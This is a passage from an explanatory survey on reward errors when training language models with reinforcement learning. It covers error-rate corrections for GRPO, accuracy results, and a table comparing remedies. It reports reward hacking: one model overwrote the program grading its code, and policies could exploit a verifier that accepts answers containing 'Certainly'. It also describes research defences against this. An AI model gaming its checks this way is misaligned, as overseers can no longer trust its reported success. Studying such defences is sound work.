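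In Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J. Without clipping, a developer could get the same effect by raising the learning rate and weakening the KL penalty.

### How much do the corrections help?

El Mansouri and colleagues first trained small language models with random errors at known rates. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after training with Dr. GRPO.

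| Model | FPR and false-negative rate | Error-free | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10%, 20% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 40%, 50% | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10%, 20% | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40%, 50% | 65.7% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

The correction raised accuracy in all 16 settings the researchers tried with Dr. GRPO, including larger models and harder problems. At lower error rates, the corrected Llama model beat the one trained without errors. They suggest that the correction can also act as regularisation, which helps a model do well on new problems. But in theory it only restores the average update of error-free training, so some of the extra 5 points may be due to chance.

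They then used real reward models and had to estimate their error rates. To do this, they set aside 20% of the training problems, about 1,500, and altered half of the correct answers to make them wrong. The number of examples needed for the estimate grows with 1/J², so the reward models with the lowest J need the most. Altered answers may also be easier to reject than a policy's own mistakes, in which case the estimated FPR would be too low.

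On GSM8K with Dr. GRPO, accuracy rose by 2.3 to 6.7 points. On programming problems, where the reward model accepted 53% of the wrong answers, accuracy rose by 1.5 points for one model and 0.1 for the other.

They also tested the formula with ordinary GRPO but without the new standard deviation, which by their own argument should leave training unchanged. But accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. If runs can differ by nearly 4 points by chance, a gain of 2 or 3 points in a single comparison is weak evidence. The consistent direction of the results across settings is more convincing.

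Cai and colleagues developed a similar correction and a second one that needs only the false-negative rate. A simple weighting shows why one rate can be enough. If the false-negative rate is 20%, each accepted response can be given a weight of 0.2 and each rejected one −0.8. A success gets 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 on average. A failure gets FPR − 0.8 on average, which equals −J, so training favours successes over failures as long as J is positive.

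Gupta and Joshi estimated the false-negative rate during training by sending about 10% of a rule-based checker's rejections to a small language model. They report that correcting for this rate raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker rejected correct answers because of their format. With real verifiers, the gains over the rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

Generating more responses does not seem to make up for reward errors. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* describes GRPO training on GSM8K with added false positives and false negatives, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The gap in accuracy remained even with many more responses per problem.

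### Why corrections fail when errors depend on the response

Error-rate corrections give the same reward to every accepted response. The earlier verifier also accepts any answer containing "Certainly". If 20% of wrong answers contain the word, the FPR is 20% and J is 0.8. After correction, an accepted answer earns 0.8/0.8 = 1 and a rejected one earns −0.2/0.8 = −0.25.

Wrong answers still earn zero on average, but those containing "Certainly" always earn 1 and the rest always earn −0.25. The policy can collect the full reward by adding the word, just as it could without the correction. As it adds the word more often, the FPR rises towards 100%, J falls towards 0, and the rates estimated before training become useless.

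Wrong answer keys cause a similar problem even when the policy has no trigger to exploit. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, ran the earlier experiment with keys made from a model's own mistakes. With such a key, the verifier always rejects the right answer and always accepts one particular mistake. Gupta and Joshi report that the correction based on the false-negative rate failed even with the true error rates. Only rechecking the labels helped.

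A correction can reduce the harm from exploitable errors if it separates good accepted responses from bad ones. One model in the survey overwrote the program grading its code. Researchers found a pattern in its internal activity that accompanied reward hacking, then reduced the advantage of responses that showed the pattern strongly. The share of responses that hacked the reward fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the model's success rate on programming problems rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. When the researchers instead suppressed the pattern only while the model wrote its answers, 72.3% of responses still hacked the reward. The method requires access to the model's internal activity, and the researchers tested it on a single exploit.

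### Comparing the remedies

According to Gupta and Joshi, only seven studies have tested defences against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Gupta and Joshi found no remedy shown to handle random errors, errors tied to particular inputs and exploitable errors together. For a sparse-reward agent, a strict threshold is an easy first step, but it needs to be combined with fresh labels if failures can score as high as successes.

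| Remedy | Errors in the test | Result | Cost or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiMI (Huang and colleagues) | Natural errors of similarity scores | With an intrinsic reward, over 50% better than that reward alone in one game of three | More missed successes; worse than no extra reward in Crafter |
| Confidence threshold (Guo and colleagues) | Natural errors of a robot judge | False positives fell from 8 to 2 | A third of true positives lost; no training run without the threshold |
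| Positive-unlabeled learning (Xu and Denil) | Exploitable errors in unfamiliar states | Matched the true reward in a lifting task | Needs a good value for η; not tested with sparse rewards |
| Retraining the judge (Gupta and Joshi) | Exploitable phrases and empty answers | Prevented all eight collapses | New phrases still fooled the judge |
| Repairing tests (Gupta and Joshi) | Incomplete programming tests | 18 repairs removed about half of the false rewards | Fixes only known weaknesses |
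| Error-rate correction (El Mansouri and colleagues; Cai and colleagues) | Random errors, format-based false negatives and real verifiers | Gains of up to 6.7 points with real verifiers | Labels or a second verifier to estimate the rates; no test on exploitable errors |
| Audits and trusted judges | Planted exploitable errors | Prevented collapse in small tasks | Correct labels for a quarter of accepted responses, or a trusted judge every second step |
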